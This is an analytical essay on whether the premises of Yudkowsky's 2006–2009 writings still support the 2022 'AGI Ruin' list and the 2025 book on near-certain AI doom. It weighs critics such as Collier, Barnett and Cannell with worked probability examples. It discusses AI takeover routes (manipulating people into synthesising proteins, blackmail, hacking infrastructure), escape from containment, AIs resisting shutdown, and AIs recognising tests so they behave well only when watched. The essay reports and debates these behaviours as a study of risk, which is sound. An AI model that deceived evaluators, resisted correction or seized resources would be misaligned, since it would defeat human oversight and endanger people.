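# Which premises of the 2006–2009 rationalist essays survive in the 2020s case for near-certain AI doom

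## The early essays, the 2022 list and the 2025 book

Eliezer Yudkowsky writes about artificial intelligence and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group formerly called the Singularity Institute. For more than twenty years he has argued that AI far more capable than people could destroy humanity. Between 2006 and 2009 he laid out the premises behind that worry in a book chapter and a long series of blog essays. In 2022, and again in 2025 with his colleague Nate Soares, he went much further, arguing that superhuman AI built by anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone.

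In 2006 Yudkowsky thought neural networks, the technique behind today's chatbots, were a poor basis for a safe machine. He hoped researchers would instead design a mind they understood and prove mathematically that its goals would stay stable. Companies have since built their systems out of neural networks, and nobody has produced such a proof. Readers disagree about how this affects the argument. Some hold that it never depended on how people build AI, others that the conclusion has persisted though its original reasons no longer hold, and others that Yudkowsky rebuilt the argument around the way companies train neural networks. Judging between these views requires knowing where he made each claim and how strongly he made it.

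### The texts and their readers

Yudkowsky released a draft of the chapter on 4 June 2006 in *Two draft papers*, an email to several transhumanist and AI mailing lists, and described it as "the new standard introductory material on Friendly AI". Friendly AI was his name for an AI designed to have goals that are good for humanity and to keep them while it improves itself. He asked people who linked to *Creating Friendly AI*, his earlier design study, to link to the draft instead. Oxford University Press published the chapter two years later as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), in an academic collection on global catastrophes edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Citations therefore usually give 2008, but a nearly final draft is dated 31 August 2006, before almost all of the blog essays.

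The collection was for people who thought about asteroid strikes and physics accidents, and who had perhaps never counted AI among the dangers. Yudkowsky (2006) warned them that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. He imagined researchers who accumulate working algorithms, get an intelligent program without knowing why it works, and merely hope it will be friendly. But the chapter does not predict doom. He wrote that not knowing how to build a friendly AI is not deadly in itself, as long as you know that you don't know. He thought it more likely that the problem was solvable but nobody would get round to solving it in time than that it was beyond human ability. He ended by hoping that humanity might win if it built AI as "the exact application of an exact art".

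The essays had a wider and less specialised readership. Yudkowsky posted them on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and from 2009 on LessWrong, a forum he founded. He posted at least seven between 26 June and 3 July 2008. Most of the essays are about reasoning in general and only some are about AI, but the abstract ones often contributed to the argument about AI. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky (2008) claimed that no argument would convince every possible mind, and concluded that programmers must put Friendliness into an AI explicitly because the AI will not reason its way there. *Value is Fragile*, posted in January 2009, is a standard reference for the claim that human values have many parts and that leaving some out spoils the result.

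Late in 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued on the blog about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, an event they nicknamed "foom". MIRI later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, in private, until it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working, and pointed out that Douglas Engelbart, inventor of the computer mouse, had pursued something like this plan in the 1960s with a gifted team and had displaced nobody. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools fed back too weakly into the process of invention. Much of the later dispute about method is likewise over whether to judge such a scenario by how similar ventures turned out, as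 Hanson did, or by the mechanism at work, as Yudkowsky did.

Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" on LessWrong in June 2022. It gives 43 numbered reasons why artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to handle the whole range of tasks that people can, would be lethal on the present course. He wrote it for people who already knew the subject and had their own favourite reasons for thinking that humanity would survive. He apologised for its organisation after failing several times to write a tidier version. He treated two basic ideas, orthogonality and instrumental convergence, as known and settled. MIRI's later edition opens with short definitions of both for readers new to the subject.

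Yudkowsky and Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They wanted to change policy and wrote the book for the general public, with an online supplement for readers who want more detail. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes three parts: the argument, a fictional story of how an AI might win, and a case for collective action to prevent it. The third part departs from Yudkowsky's position in 2006, when he wrote that he would certainly not argue for restrictions on the use of supercomputers in AI research. By 2025 he wanted humanity to stop short of building superintelligence.

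### Neural networks, goals and means

A neural network is a very large piece of arithmetic. The input, such as a sentence or a picture, goes in as a list of numbers. The program multiplies those numbers by other numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. It then applies a simple rule, such as replacing every negative total with zero, and passes the new list to the next layer, which does the same with different weights. The last layer produces another list of numbers, which in a chatbot gives a probability for each possible next word. Large models have billions of weights. Before training, the weights are random, so the output is meaningless.

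Gradient descent is the usual procedure for finding better weights. Engineers choose a loss, a number that is large when the output is far from the one they want. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss for every weight: whether a slight increase in that weight would raise the loss or lower it, and how steeply. The computer moves each weight a small step downhill,

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step, and then repeats the whole thing on further examples. Take a toy network with a single weight, which turns an input x into w·x, and suppose that the input 2 ought to give 6. The loss is (2w − 6)² and the weight starts at 1. The slope there is −16, so with η = 0.05 the weight moves to 1.8. The next step takes it to 2.28, and after that it creeps towards 3. Nobody typed in the 3.

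Anyone can see what training has found in a model with one weight, but when a model has billions, engineers have every number and still cannot read its goals or reasoning from them. People call this opacity. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to growing a plant, which takes water, soil and sunlight but very little knowledge of DNA. The second chapter and its page in the online supplement are therefore titled *Grown, Not Crafted*.

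The other two ideas concern goals and are not specific to neural networks. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that is superb at chemistry, logistics and persuasion but whose only final goal is to have more paperclips exist. Its skill at chemistry would not make it care about people. The thesis concerns only what is possible, and by itself it doesn't establish how likely any actual training run is to produce such an AI.

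Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. The paperclip maximiser and a machine whose only goal is to compute more digits of pi would both do better with more electricity and more computers, and both would fail if somebody switched them off. MIRI says such a system need not hate people to be dangerous, because they are made of atoms that it could use for something else. Yudkowsky wrote nearly the same sentence in the 2006 chapter.

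### What "near-certain" covers

Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AGI with a less than fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, if it carried out an engineering task big enough to stop anyone else from building a lethal AI. He set the bar this low because he anticipated that readers would think he was demanding a guarantee of safety. If there are any survivors, he wrote, you solved the problem. He thinks even a significant chance of survivors is out of reach on the present course.

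Yudkowsky added that whoever got as far as "less than roughly certain to kill everybody" could probably get the risk under 5% with only slightly more effort. He offered no calculation for the 5%, but the remark reflects his view that there is hardly any middle ground between knowing how to aim such a system and not knowing, and that at present people do not know. Someone who puts the risk at 30% usually has in mind a problem that engineers might half solve. To get from that moderate worry to Yudkowsky's position, one needs reasons for thinking that partial competence barely reduces the risk.

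Yudkowsky thinks it is possible to align a superintelligence. If we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that actually work, he thinks we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Human science might well find those ideas unaided if it had a century and unlimited retries. The problem, in his view, is the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system able to kill everyone, because nobody can correct a failure after that. His near-certainty of doom applies to people who have only present knowledge, little time and one attempt.

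The book's claim is also conditional, in a way that matters more for forecasting. It assumes that AI is built with techniques and an understanding of AI anything like today's. According to AI Frontiers, its authors chose the "if" in the title deliberately, and they point to the Cold War and the ozone layer as dangers that humanity dealt with. They describe the conclusion as an easy call, like predicting that a strong chess program will beat a human without being able to predict its moves.

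Let B stand for "someone builds superhuman AI by anything like present methods" and D for "everyone dies because of AI". Then

P(D) = P(D | B) · P(B) + P(D | not B) · P(not B).

The doom case is about P(D | B), while an overall forecast is about P(D). Suppose, for illustration, that P(D | B) is 0.95 and that there is a 40% chance that anyone builds superintelligence before governments stop it or better methods arrive. The first term is then 0.38, so a person could agree with the title of the book and still expect humanity to survive. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 95% is also making a political prediction that nobody will stop in time.

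In the 2022 list the two numbers are close because Yudkowsky treated B as nearly certain. He argued that graphics chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps spreading, so restraint by the leading companies only delays the deadline unless hardware and software progress both halt worldwide. The list mentioned such a halt as an exception, whereas the 2025 book recommends something close to it. This could explain why the book's final part is more hopeful than the list, even if the estimate of what happens if someone builds superhuman AI did not change.

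### Seven premises and how to test them

The table lists seven premises from the early essays and where each first appears in them. Some of the premises are older than the essays, and the short labels are blunter than the original wording. An expected utility maximiser is an agent that acts as if it gives each outcome a number and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the new one.

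| Premise | First text | What Yudkowsky claimed |
|---|---|---|
| No argument persuades every mind | *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, June 2008 | For any argument, some possible mind rejects it |
| Human values are complex | A remark in the 2006 chapter, then *Value is Fragile*, January 2009 | Values have many parts and no short description |
| Advanced AI maximises expected utility | The 2006 chapter, in a looser form | A powerful AI is a process that steers the future towards a target |
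| Neural networks are the wrong road | The 2006 chapter | Their users cannot see how they decide, which makes them unfit for Friendly AI |
| Friendliness must be proved | The 2006 chapter | Machine-checked proof could keep an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself |
| Takeoff is sudden | The 2006 chapter, then the debate with Hanson | Self-improvement could carry an AI far past human ability in a very short time |
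| A causal model outranks reference classes | *The Weak Inside View*, late 2008, in the debate with Hanson | For something truly new, reason from the mechanism and not from loosely similar cases |

The labels on proof and takeoff overstate what Yudkowsky first wrote. He introduced proof as "one way" an AI might remain knowably stable, although he also said that Friendly AI as he proposed it required an AI to preserve its target precisely through repeated self-improvement. He thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, but he declined to give narrow confidence intervals and wanted plans that would not fail badly if the jumps never came. Because he did not express certainty on these points, it would be unfair to say he later abandoned it.

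A premise counts as kept if the 2022 list or the 2025 book relies on the same claim, in substance, for the same purpose. It counts as reworded if a recognisable version remains, such as a weaker claim or the old claim with a new argument supporting it. It counts as dropped if Yudkowsky has abandoned it or if no step of the later argument uses it. The lack of any mention is, alone, poor evidence that a premise was dropped. For example, the 2022 list contains no argument for orthogonality because Yudkowsky considered the matter closed.

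Whether a premise is load-bearing is a separate question. The test is to stop assuming the premise, which is weaker than assuming its opposite, and leave everything else in place. The premise is load-bearing if this substantially lowers the probability of extinction given that someone builds superhuman AI by present methods.

Two claims from the 2022 list, neither of them among the seven, show how the results of removing a claim can differ. The first is part of Yudkowsky's favourite illustration of how an AI might kill everyone, in which it orders proteins by email and tricks someone into mixing them, as the first stage of building microscopic machines. Removing the microscopic machines changes little, provided the AI has some other path to power, and the 2025 book suggests several, from blackmail to hacked infrastructure. The second claim is that people must get things right on the first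 critical try, because they could not recover from a failure and learn from it. Yudkowsky wrote that practically all of the real lethality comes from this requirement, so by his own account doom would no longer be near-certain without it.

The later case is damaged if Yudkowsky dropped a premise that the argument needs and put nothing in its place. Dropping a premise that the argument never needed does no harm, and a premise he kept may also be unnecessary. Two premises can each be enough to support the same step, so that removing either one makes no difference but removing both makes the step fail. Where that looks possible, the test has to delete them together.

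## The view that the case never depended on how AI is built

In 2006 Yudkowsky hoped for an AI whose designers understood it, but companies built something else. Defenders of the later case think this matters very little. The critic Clara Collier guessed that Yudkowsky and Soares would call architecture, the basic design of an AI system, unimportant to how a superintelligence behaves. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, answered "Yes! Exactly!" in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). In a December 2025 comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Duncan Sabien, another MIRI employee, wrote, speaking for himself, that the choice between symbolic AI (programs made of explicit symbols and rules) and deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) "was never a crux". If they are right, the doom case would be no weaker even if Yudkowsky's early verdict on neural networks was entirely wrong.

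### The argument without neural networks

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction written mainly by Rob Bensinger and reviewed by Yudkowsky and Soares, first argues that AI will not stop at human ability and then turns to goals. Bensinger's example is Stockfish, a chess program that keeps trying to win and changes its plan whenever its opponent blocks it. He thinks any system that can finish long projects in an unpredictable world must be just as persistent, because the work requires it to keep pushing the world towards one outcome. In his view, this is true however the system is built, and even if it has no feelings or desires.

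Because of orthogonality, kindness doesn't come with this skill. Either the builders put it there or the building process happens to produce it.

Most goals then turn people into an obstacle or a resource. If an AI wants to move a ball up a hill, Bensinger writes, a person standing in the way is an obstacle just as a wall is. So is a person who tries to switch the AI off or give it a different goal, since either would leave the ball at the bottom. People could also get in the way by building a rival AI. Even an AI that people could not threaten might use up the resources they need to live, or heat the planet with its industry until nobody could survive. Some optimists expect an AI to keep people as trading partners, because in economics even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade. Bensinger replies that this fails once one side gains more by overpowering the other, and that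 people stopped "trading" with horses when they had cars.

Only a narrow range of goals would avoid all this, and it is hard to build an AI that has one of them. Sabien thinks it is easier "by many orders of magnitude" to create a very capable system that doesn't care about people than one that does.

Bensinger imagines a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people, which gives them about two centuries of thought every week. He concedes that experiments would slow them down, but not enough to help the builders. So if the builders get the system wrong, they lose and cannot try again.

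Harms adopted a summary of the 2025 book by Peter Wildeford, another of its reviewers, which makes it possible to check how much of this depends on technique. Wildeford lists five claims:

- Superintelligence is possible and will come eventually.
- AI minds are alien, and nobody knows how to give them reliable human values.
- Training an AI to be nice does not work.
- Nearly any AI will want power.
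- People get only one chance.

From these claims, Wildeford draws the book's conclusions that extinction is nearly certain whoever builds superintelligence, that the world should halt development, and that governments should at least prepare to be able to halt it. Harms used the summary to argue that the book's case doesn't require rapid self-improvement, but it also helps show whether the case depends on how AI is built. Wildeford supports only the claims about alien minds and training with facts about present methods, such as gradient descent. Without those facts, the two claims reduce to the claim that nobody knows how to choose a superintelligence's values. Harms remembers the early argument as having the same problem, since people knew neither how to write the right values by hand nor how to write a process that would find them.

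### Two openings to the same list

In June 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that readers who didn't know what orthogonality and instrumental convergence were, or didn't see why they were true, needed a different introduction. People had been telling him to stop rearguing old disputes, and he granted that no big funder in effective altruism, a charitable movement that pays for much AI safety work, seemed to deny either idea.

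MIRI's later edition of the list omits the warning and opens with three sources of danger: orthogonality, the difficulty of alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its builders intend), and instrumental convergence. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence together are supposed to show that somebody has to solve alignment. Yudkowsky then offers "further reasons" why solving it might be too hard for today's research community.

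Much of the list would not matter if either of the two general ideas in the new opening were false. But both could be true in a world where alignment was easy, so they cannot be what makes doom nearly certain. Yudkowsky could therefore leave them out of the original without leaving out the source of his confidence.

That source is in the difficulties, several of which concern present methods. Item 10, for example, is about training. Engineers cannot let a lethal system act, see whether it kills anyone and then correct it, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky wrote that a "huge amount of lethality" comes from this on anything resembling the present approach. He added in brackets that some generalisation of the point probably holds outside that approach too, because nobody would be working on a live, unaligned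 superintelligence to align it. Harms and Sabien need this broader claim, but Yudkowsky gives it only one sentence, while he gives the version about training several paragraphs.

### Why deep learning is supposed to make it worse

Sabien argues that the change of technique strengthened the argument. As he understands Yudkowsky, the early claim was that alignment would be hard even if people built the machine from parts they thoroughly understood. Sabien says the problem is harder now because people understand less than that.

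Sabien compares this with an older dispute. People used to assume that a competent lab would keep a dangerous AI on a sealed computer, reachable only through a few trusted employees, and MIRI argued that a clever enough system would get out anyway. Labs now feed their systems the whole internet and let anybody talk to them. Sabien thinks it would be odd to hold this against MIRI, and he is right about that example, because an argument that strict containment would fail still applies when containment is weaker.

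But deep learning is the worse case only if we lost understanding and gained nothing useful in return, and I don't think we can settle that without looking at how deep learning works.

 

A programmer in 2006 would have had to define harm for an AI, whereas a network trained on billions of human-written sentences learns a good deal about how people use the word without being given a definition. This knowledge may not help, because, as Bensinger warns, an AI can answer an ethics test as its developers wish without having human values. Still, the older design lacked this knowledge, and whether having it makes up for the loss of understanding is a question about how AI is built.

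Sabien was replying to a critic who remembered Yudkowsky favouring symbolic AI as late as about 2016. The critic called that memory unreliable in a note added to the thread on 18 January 2026, so it is poor evidence of what Yudkowsky believed. Sabien conceded that some of Yudkowsky's guesses about techniques had turned out wrong.

### What people can do in time

Yudkowsky does not claim that alignment is impossible, since he imagines a "textbook from the future" that would explain how to do it. His example of the kind of simple idea it might contain is the rule that replaces every negative total in a network with zero. For decades, most networks instead used an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. Its slope is never more than a quarter, and gradient descent multiplies the slopes of successive layers, so over ten layers the curves alone shrink the training signal at least a millionfold. The simpler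 rule has a slope of 1 for every positive total. People could have used it much earlier if they had known how well it worked. Yudkowsky expects the answers to alignment to look just as simple in hindsight, but he expects people to face the first critical try without them.

The case is therefore not strictly independent of architecture. People who had the textbook could choose a design they knew how to align, and Sabien allows that the design would matter if a particular one made reliable alignment possible at all. His and Harms's argument requires that no design within reach will be alignable by the time somebody builds a superintelligence with it. That is a forecast about research, and it depends on how easy the systems are to study and how much researchers can learn about stronger systems from weaker ones, both of which vary with the technique.

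### From possible to probable

To get a probability out of orthogonality, one also needs to know how likely a given way of building AI is to produce each possible mind. Let p(g | m) be the chance that method m produces an AI with goal g, and let L(g) be the chance that everyone dies if it does. Adding up over all the goals gives

P(D | m) = Σ p(g | m) · L(g).

Suppose there are a thousand possible goals, of which 999 are certain to be lethal and one is safe. A method that picks one at random, with equal odds for each, gives a 99.9% chance of doom, while a method that picks the safe goal 60% of the time gives a 40% chance. In both cases, orthogonality is true and most goals are lethal.

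Instrumental convergence is a claim about tendencies. It makes L(g) high for most goals, provided that the AI can win and has no better option than to fight. The difficulty of aiming affects p(g | m), and here the argument needs a claim about all methods. A review for Lawfare, a site about law and national security, lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The comparison with losing to a chess program helps answer only the second.

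Bensinger came close to an argument that doesn't depend on how AI is built. In one of the ten basic reasons for worry he set out in April 2023, he imagined drawing a plan at random from all the plans that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious feat, such as inventing a fast computer emulation of a human brain. He thought that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, because plans that work tend to include gathering resources and removing threats. The thought experiment involves no AI, but a random draw is itself a method of choosing plans. To connect it with real systems, Bensinger also had to argue that current machine learning is on track to produce things that are more like randomly drawn plans, in the ways that matter, than like the plans of a civilisation of human geniuses.

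Some of his other reasons would apply to almost any design. He thought that general intelligence would quickly far outstrip people, that human kindness depends on complicated machinery in the brain, and that complex new software usually fails in unexpected ways. Others concerned the situation in 2023, when he thought that AI might arrive within five or fifteen years, that nobody knew how to align it, and that few people were taking the danger seriously. The last two, that machine learning is opaque and that nobody could see a way to inspect a system's thoughts, are about neural networks. He considered each difficulty solvable on its own but the combination very dark, and he did not claim to be totally confident.

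Readers had the same disagreement under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026), a critical rereading of the list by a LessWrong user called lc. One commenter doubted orthogonality because the AIs that companies make do not seem to have wildly alien goals. Another replied that orthogonality was never a claim about what a particular training process would produce, and called it necessary but not sufficient for Yudkowsky's conclusion. The first commenter then argued more narrowly that learning by imitating people certainly doesn't sample evenly from all possible minds, and that this is a reason to be more hopeful. That argument doesn't refute orthogonality, but it is a good objection to inferring near-certain doom from it.

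In *The Problem*, Bensinger warns that not knowing an AI's goals doesn't make the odds fifty-fifty, just as having two possible outcomes doesn't give a lottery ticket an even chance of winning. He is right, but people know a lottery's odds because they know how the draw works, and the odds for an AI likewise depend on the process that builds it.

Harms and Sabien would do better to reply that a small target is hard to hit by luck and that people have no way to aim at it. This argument covers unfamiliar designs as well as familiar ones. It assumes that the building process doesn't itself lean towards the target, though not that all outcomes are equally likely. Breeders made dogs friendly to people long before anyone knew genetics, so lack of understanding doesn't guarantee a miss. Bensinger would presumably answer with his example of a tiger whose trainer has taught it not to eat him. The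 tiger doesn't share the trainer's wish to live, and it might attack if it were hungry or a little cleverer. Deciding whether a trained AI is more like the dog or the tiger requires evidence about training.

The critic lc raised a related objection to the list. Much of its argument, lc thought, depends on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" and "dangerous level of intelligence," but Yudkowsky never says where those levels begin. This is a particular problem for an argument about all possible designs, which may be sound for an AI of unlimited ability and still leave open how much useful safety work people can get from weaker systems first.

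MIRI's research leaders would put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not act aggressively and soon. Not everyone on their side thinks the published argument justifies that much confidence. A reply under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, apparently by Harms himself, concedes that the book does not prove building superintelligence would kill everyone. Its writer finds it easy to predict that a godlike AI with the wrong goals would crush people, but hard to predict the state of alignment research when somebody first builds a superintelligence.

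Yudkowsky and Soares do not appear to have published an account in 2026 of what they think has changed. The closest substitute is Sabien's comments from December 2025. He wrote that events since 2015 had on the whole strengthened the case for concern, and that MIRI's predictions about deception, hacking and unintended drives were coming true in current systems. If they are, that is evidence that neural networks trained by present methods are more likely to have bad goals, but it is much weaker evidence about a mind built in another way.

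## The view that the conclusion outlived its reasons

Harms and Sabien see it as a strength of the doom case that the argument is much the same whether engineers design an AI or train one. This can also look suspicious, because if someone keeps a belief for twenty years while their reasons for it change a great deal, those reasons may never have been why they held it.

Probability theory makes the suspicion more precise. Take for granted that somebody builds superhuman AI, and let G mean that engineers grow it by training instead of designing it by hand. Then

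P(D) = P(D | G) · P(G) + P(D | not G) · P(not G).

The figure on the left is a weighted average of the two conditional figures, so it must lie between them. Suppose somebody in 2006 thought design and training equally likely, and put the chance of doom at 80% with design and 96% with training. Their overall figure was 88%. It rises to 96% if training is the method used and falls to 80% if design is. Nobody can consistently raise their estimate in both cases, and somebody who would have said 96% either way can't offer training as a reason for the 96%.

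### Collier's review

Clara Collier, a rationalist who worries about superintelligence herself, reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the magazine Asterisk. In *More Was Possible* (2025), she accused them of drawing their old conclusion from new facts that should have made a difference. In the second chapter, they argue that AIs will have strange, alien values because companies grow them, and nobody can type ethics into something they grow. Collier finds this argument broadly reasonable on its own. But Yudkowsky also predicted alien values in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would craft the AI. On her reading, his reason then was that an AI's values would change suddenly and drastically while it improved itself into a superintelligence. If that is the real danger, it hardly matters how people built the weaker system it started from, and she can't see why the book spends so long on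 it.

She also thinks that growing an AI might help. Companies train their models on human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking, and the misbehaviour she had seen by 2025 had familiar causes. Chatbots flatter people into dependence, for example, because flattery keeps customers coming back. Yudkowsky and Soares offer "Sydney" as an example of an AI growing into an alien shape. Sydney was the personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and it raged at a journalist after failing to break up his marriage. Collier thought it sounded like a jealous ex-girlfriend. She added that open hostility like Sydney's was vanishingly rare by then, even though ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. Developers had therefore evidently found a remedy, she argued, and the book leaves it out.

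Collier agrees that the remedy may not work on much more capable systems. But she objects that Yudkowsky and Soares use the failures of present systems as evidence of danger, and later maintain that future systems will be too different for present research to help. She calls their thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". The fifth chapter, on why an AI with alien goals would kill us, answers objections, for example that people might be useful to it, trade with it or make good pets. People had raised all these objections by 2008.

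It is reasonable to treat bad behaviour as stronger evidence about an AI's goals than good behaviour, because an AI with good goals and one with bad goals would both behave well most of the time. Suppose that an AI with good goals misbehaves in 10% of tests and one with bad goals in 30%. Starting from even odds, one bad result raises the chance of bad goals to 75%, while one good result lowers it only to about 44%, but good results are far more common. If AIs with bad goals learn to recognise tests and behave well in them, the gap between the two rates closes, and good behaviour is then no evidence of good goals. Yudkowsky and Soares can defend giving chatbots' good behaviour little weight, but they need the argument about recognising tests to give it none.

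In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms disputed Collier's history, saying that as far as he remembers, the early argument was never that values would shift during self-improvement. The 2006 chapter mostly supports him. Yudkowsky divided the possible failures into philosophical ones, in which the builders choose the wrong target, and technical ones, in which they wrongly assume that a system will work outside the conditions they tested it in. Neither requires the AI to rewrite itself. The second is close to item 10 of the 2022 list, about good behaviour in safe conditions failing to carry over to dangerous ones. Collier is right that Yudkowsky also worried about keeping goals stable through self-improvement, but he had other worries, and at least one of them survived the change of technique.

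Harms was less convincing about why the book discusses particular architectures. Some of his reasons concern presentation, namely that readers know ChatGPT and that the discussion shows the authors understand how such systems work. But he also called ignorance of the inner workings of today's AIs a "massive" reason why they are hard to align. That makes the architecture part of the evidence, so Collier can fairly ask how far the estimate would fall if researchers learned to read a network's goals.

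In a reply under Harms's post, Collier said she would agree with a book arguing that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high. Her complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares tried to prove a much stronger claim, that every present plan is certain to fail, and did not succeed. So even on her account, much of the old worry is sound, but the certainty lacks support.

### A worry from 1879

*AI Doomerism in 1879* (Gross, 2025) reproduces a chapter by the novelist George Eliot. The chapter's narrator has seen a machine at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and rejects the bad ones. He imagines machines that draw conclusions, then find true premises, and finally feed, repair and reproduce themselves. His friend Trost objects that machines depend on people. The narrator doubts that they always will, and expects natural selection to drive humanity out once machines no longer need people.

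In the comments, Matthew Barnett, who has written a lot about AI forecasting, argued that this is awkward for people who say their fear of AI comes from a technical understanding of deep learning. He reasoned that if somebody could foresee the core worry more than a century ago, its basis can't be deeply technical. He suggested that it might instead be a philosophical attitude that artificial life is bad or dangerous by default and biological life is preferable.

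One reader compared this to dismissing the Wright brothers because Leonardo da Vinci had already believed in flying machines. Barnett answered that he disagreed only with people who think doom is probable, not with those who think it is possible. The reader then conceded that arguments a Victorian could follow might justify a risk above 5%, but definitely not one above 90%.

Another commenter said that the main arguments were never presented as coming from deep learning. They are attempts to make intuitions about agency and goals rigorous, and many of them are older than the technique. Barnett pointed to the publisher's description of the book, which predicts death from AI built with "anything remotely like current techniques". The commenters rightly thought it silly to treat a blurb as a guide to the argument. But Yudkowsky and Soares state the same condition in the book itself, so their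 argument must depend partly on present methods.

The strength of the evidence needed from modern AI depends on how probable one thought doom was beforehand. Barnett imagined somebody who reaches 5% by abstract reasoning and 95% after seeing modern AI, and he thought MIRI's position was broadly similar, though perhaps less extreme. That person's odds of doom go from 1 to 19 to 19 to 1, so the new evidence would have to be 361 times as likely in a doomed world as in a safe one. Three independent findings, each about seven times as likely in a doomed world, would be about enough. That is a lot to expect from facts about gradient descent, especially if they overlap. Someone who starts at 80% needs a factor of less than five to reach 95%, but then has to defend the 80% without mentioning neural networks.

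A third commenter found no tension. A person might always have thought AI would be deadly if it came soon, and then seen from test scores that it was coming soon. This explains why their overall forecast of doom would rise. It does less to explain confidence in the claim in the book's title, which already assumes that somebody builds the AI. Early arrival affects that claim only by leaving less time for research.

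Eliot's chapter also contains very little of Yudkowsky's argument. Her people lose because machines outcompete them and because, with nothing to do, they waste away. Nobody tries to give a machine a goal and fails. The chapter has no counterpart to orthogonality or the first critical try, and when Trost demands to know whose premises these are, the narrator replies that "Nobody really holds them." Burden et al. (2023) call the alignment problem a refinement of the concerns in *Frankenstein* and in Samuel Butler's "Darwin Among the Machines", which seems about right for Eliot too. A fear like hers can lead someone to look for an argument, but it is not itself that argument.

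Barnett also thought that Yudkowsky had long warned of a significant risk but began to argue for a high probability of catastrophe only around the time deep learning emerged. The early texts support this. In 2006 Yudkowsky thought the problem was probably solvable, and *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described their institute's purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe. So the conclusion changed, which complicates the case made by Barnett's own side. Yudkowsky still predicted that AI would have alien values, but he came to think people were much less likely to avoid the consequences.

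### Forecasters who expected a brain

Jacob Cannell, who often writes about AI and neuroscience on LessWrong, thinks Yudkowsky was wrong at the start and that the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil were right in most ways that matter. Moravec and Kurzweil expected general AI to resemble the brain so closely that it would almost be an emulation of one. According to Cannell, they weren't very worried because such a machine would be a natural extension of humanity, as in the title of Moravec's book *Mind Children*, and the transition would be easier to manage.

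His evidence is that deep learning took many of its methods from neuroscience and arrived at others that work like circuits in the brain. In his view, the brain is a simple learning algorithm that acquires nearly everything it knows from experience, and AI improved when companies ran similar algorithms on much more hardware, not when programs rewrote their own source code. Engineers can make a "distilled" copy of a network by recording what it does with a great many inputs and training a second network on the record. He also argues that companies are distilling human thought when they train language models on what people have written.

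Moravec and Kurzweil deserve credit for this, and Yudkowsky's early picture of AI deserves less trust because of it. Cannell also concludes that the danger is smaller, but the evidence for that is thinner. If the brain's algorithm learns nearly all its content, an AI that shares the algorithm might not share human values, because its values would depend on what it learned from. Cannell's conclusion therefore depends on the argument about copying. A distilled network resembles the original on inputs like those in the record, but people have recorded only a small part of what they think and do. A network could reproduce the writing of kind people without sharing their values. Engineers also train models by rewarding success at tasks, and in that training the model isn't copying anybody.

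Moravec's calm also depended on a value judgement. Someone who regards machines as humanity's children may accept being replaced by them, so his lack of alarm was not quite a forecast that people would survive.

Still, Cannell's argument supports the commenter who, replying to lc's rereading of the 2022 list, denied that imitating people samples evenly from all possible minds. Imitation makes some goals more likely than others, and it's reasonable to expect that people could live with some of the more likely ones.

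### One belief, two possible histories

Suppose a conclusion follows from either of two independent arguments, each with an 80% chance of being sound. The chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%. Refuting one argument lowers that chance to 80%. Someone can still reasonably believe the conclusion, though with less confidence unless a new argument replaces the refuted one.

Someone who held the conclusion first would also produce a new argument, because they would keep looking until they found one, whether or not the conclusion was true. An outside observer would see both people lose one reason, gain another and keep their belief.

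Yudkowsky's reasons don't fit either description very well, because the old and new ones overlap. In both periods he assumed that good values are a small target and that nobody knows how to hit it. Only his account of how people would miss has changed. According to Harms, Yudkowsky said the book makes little of *Value is Fragile* because current methods are too poor to produce a near miss, such as an AI that cares about love and happiness but not music. He now expects an AI to get parts of the goal roughly right in training but to go far astray outside training. So he did revise a premise when the technology changed. The revision made the outlook worse, however, and a sceptic will want to see one that improved it.

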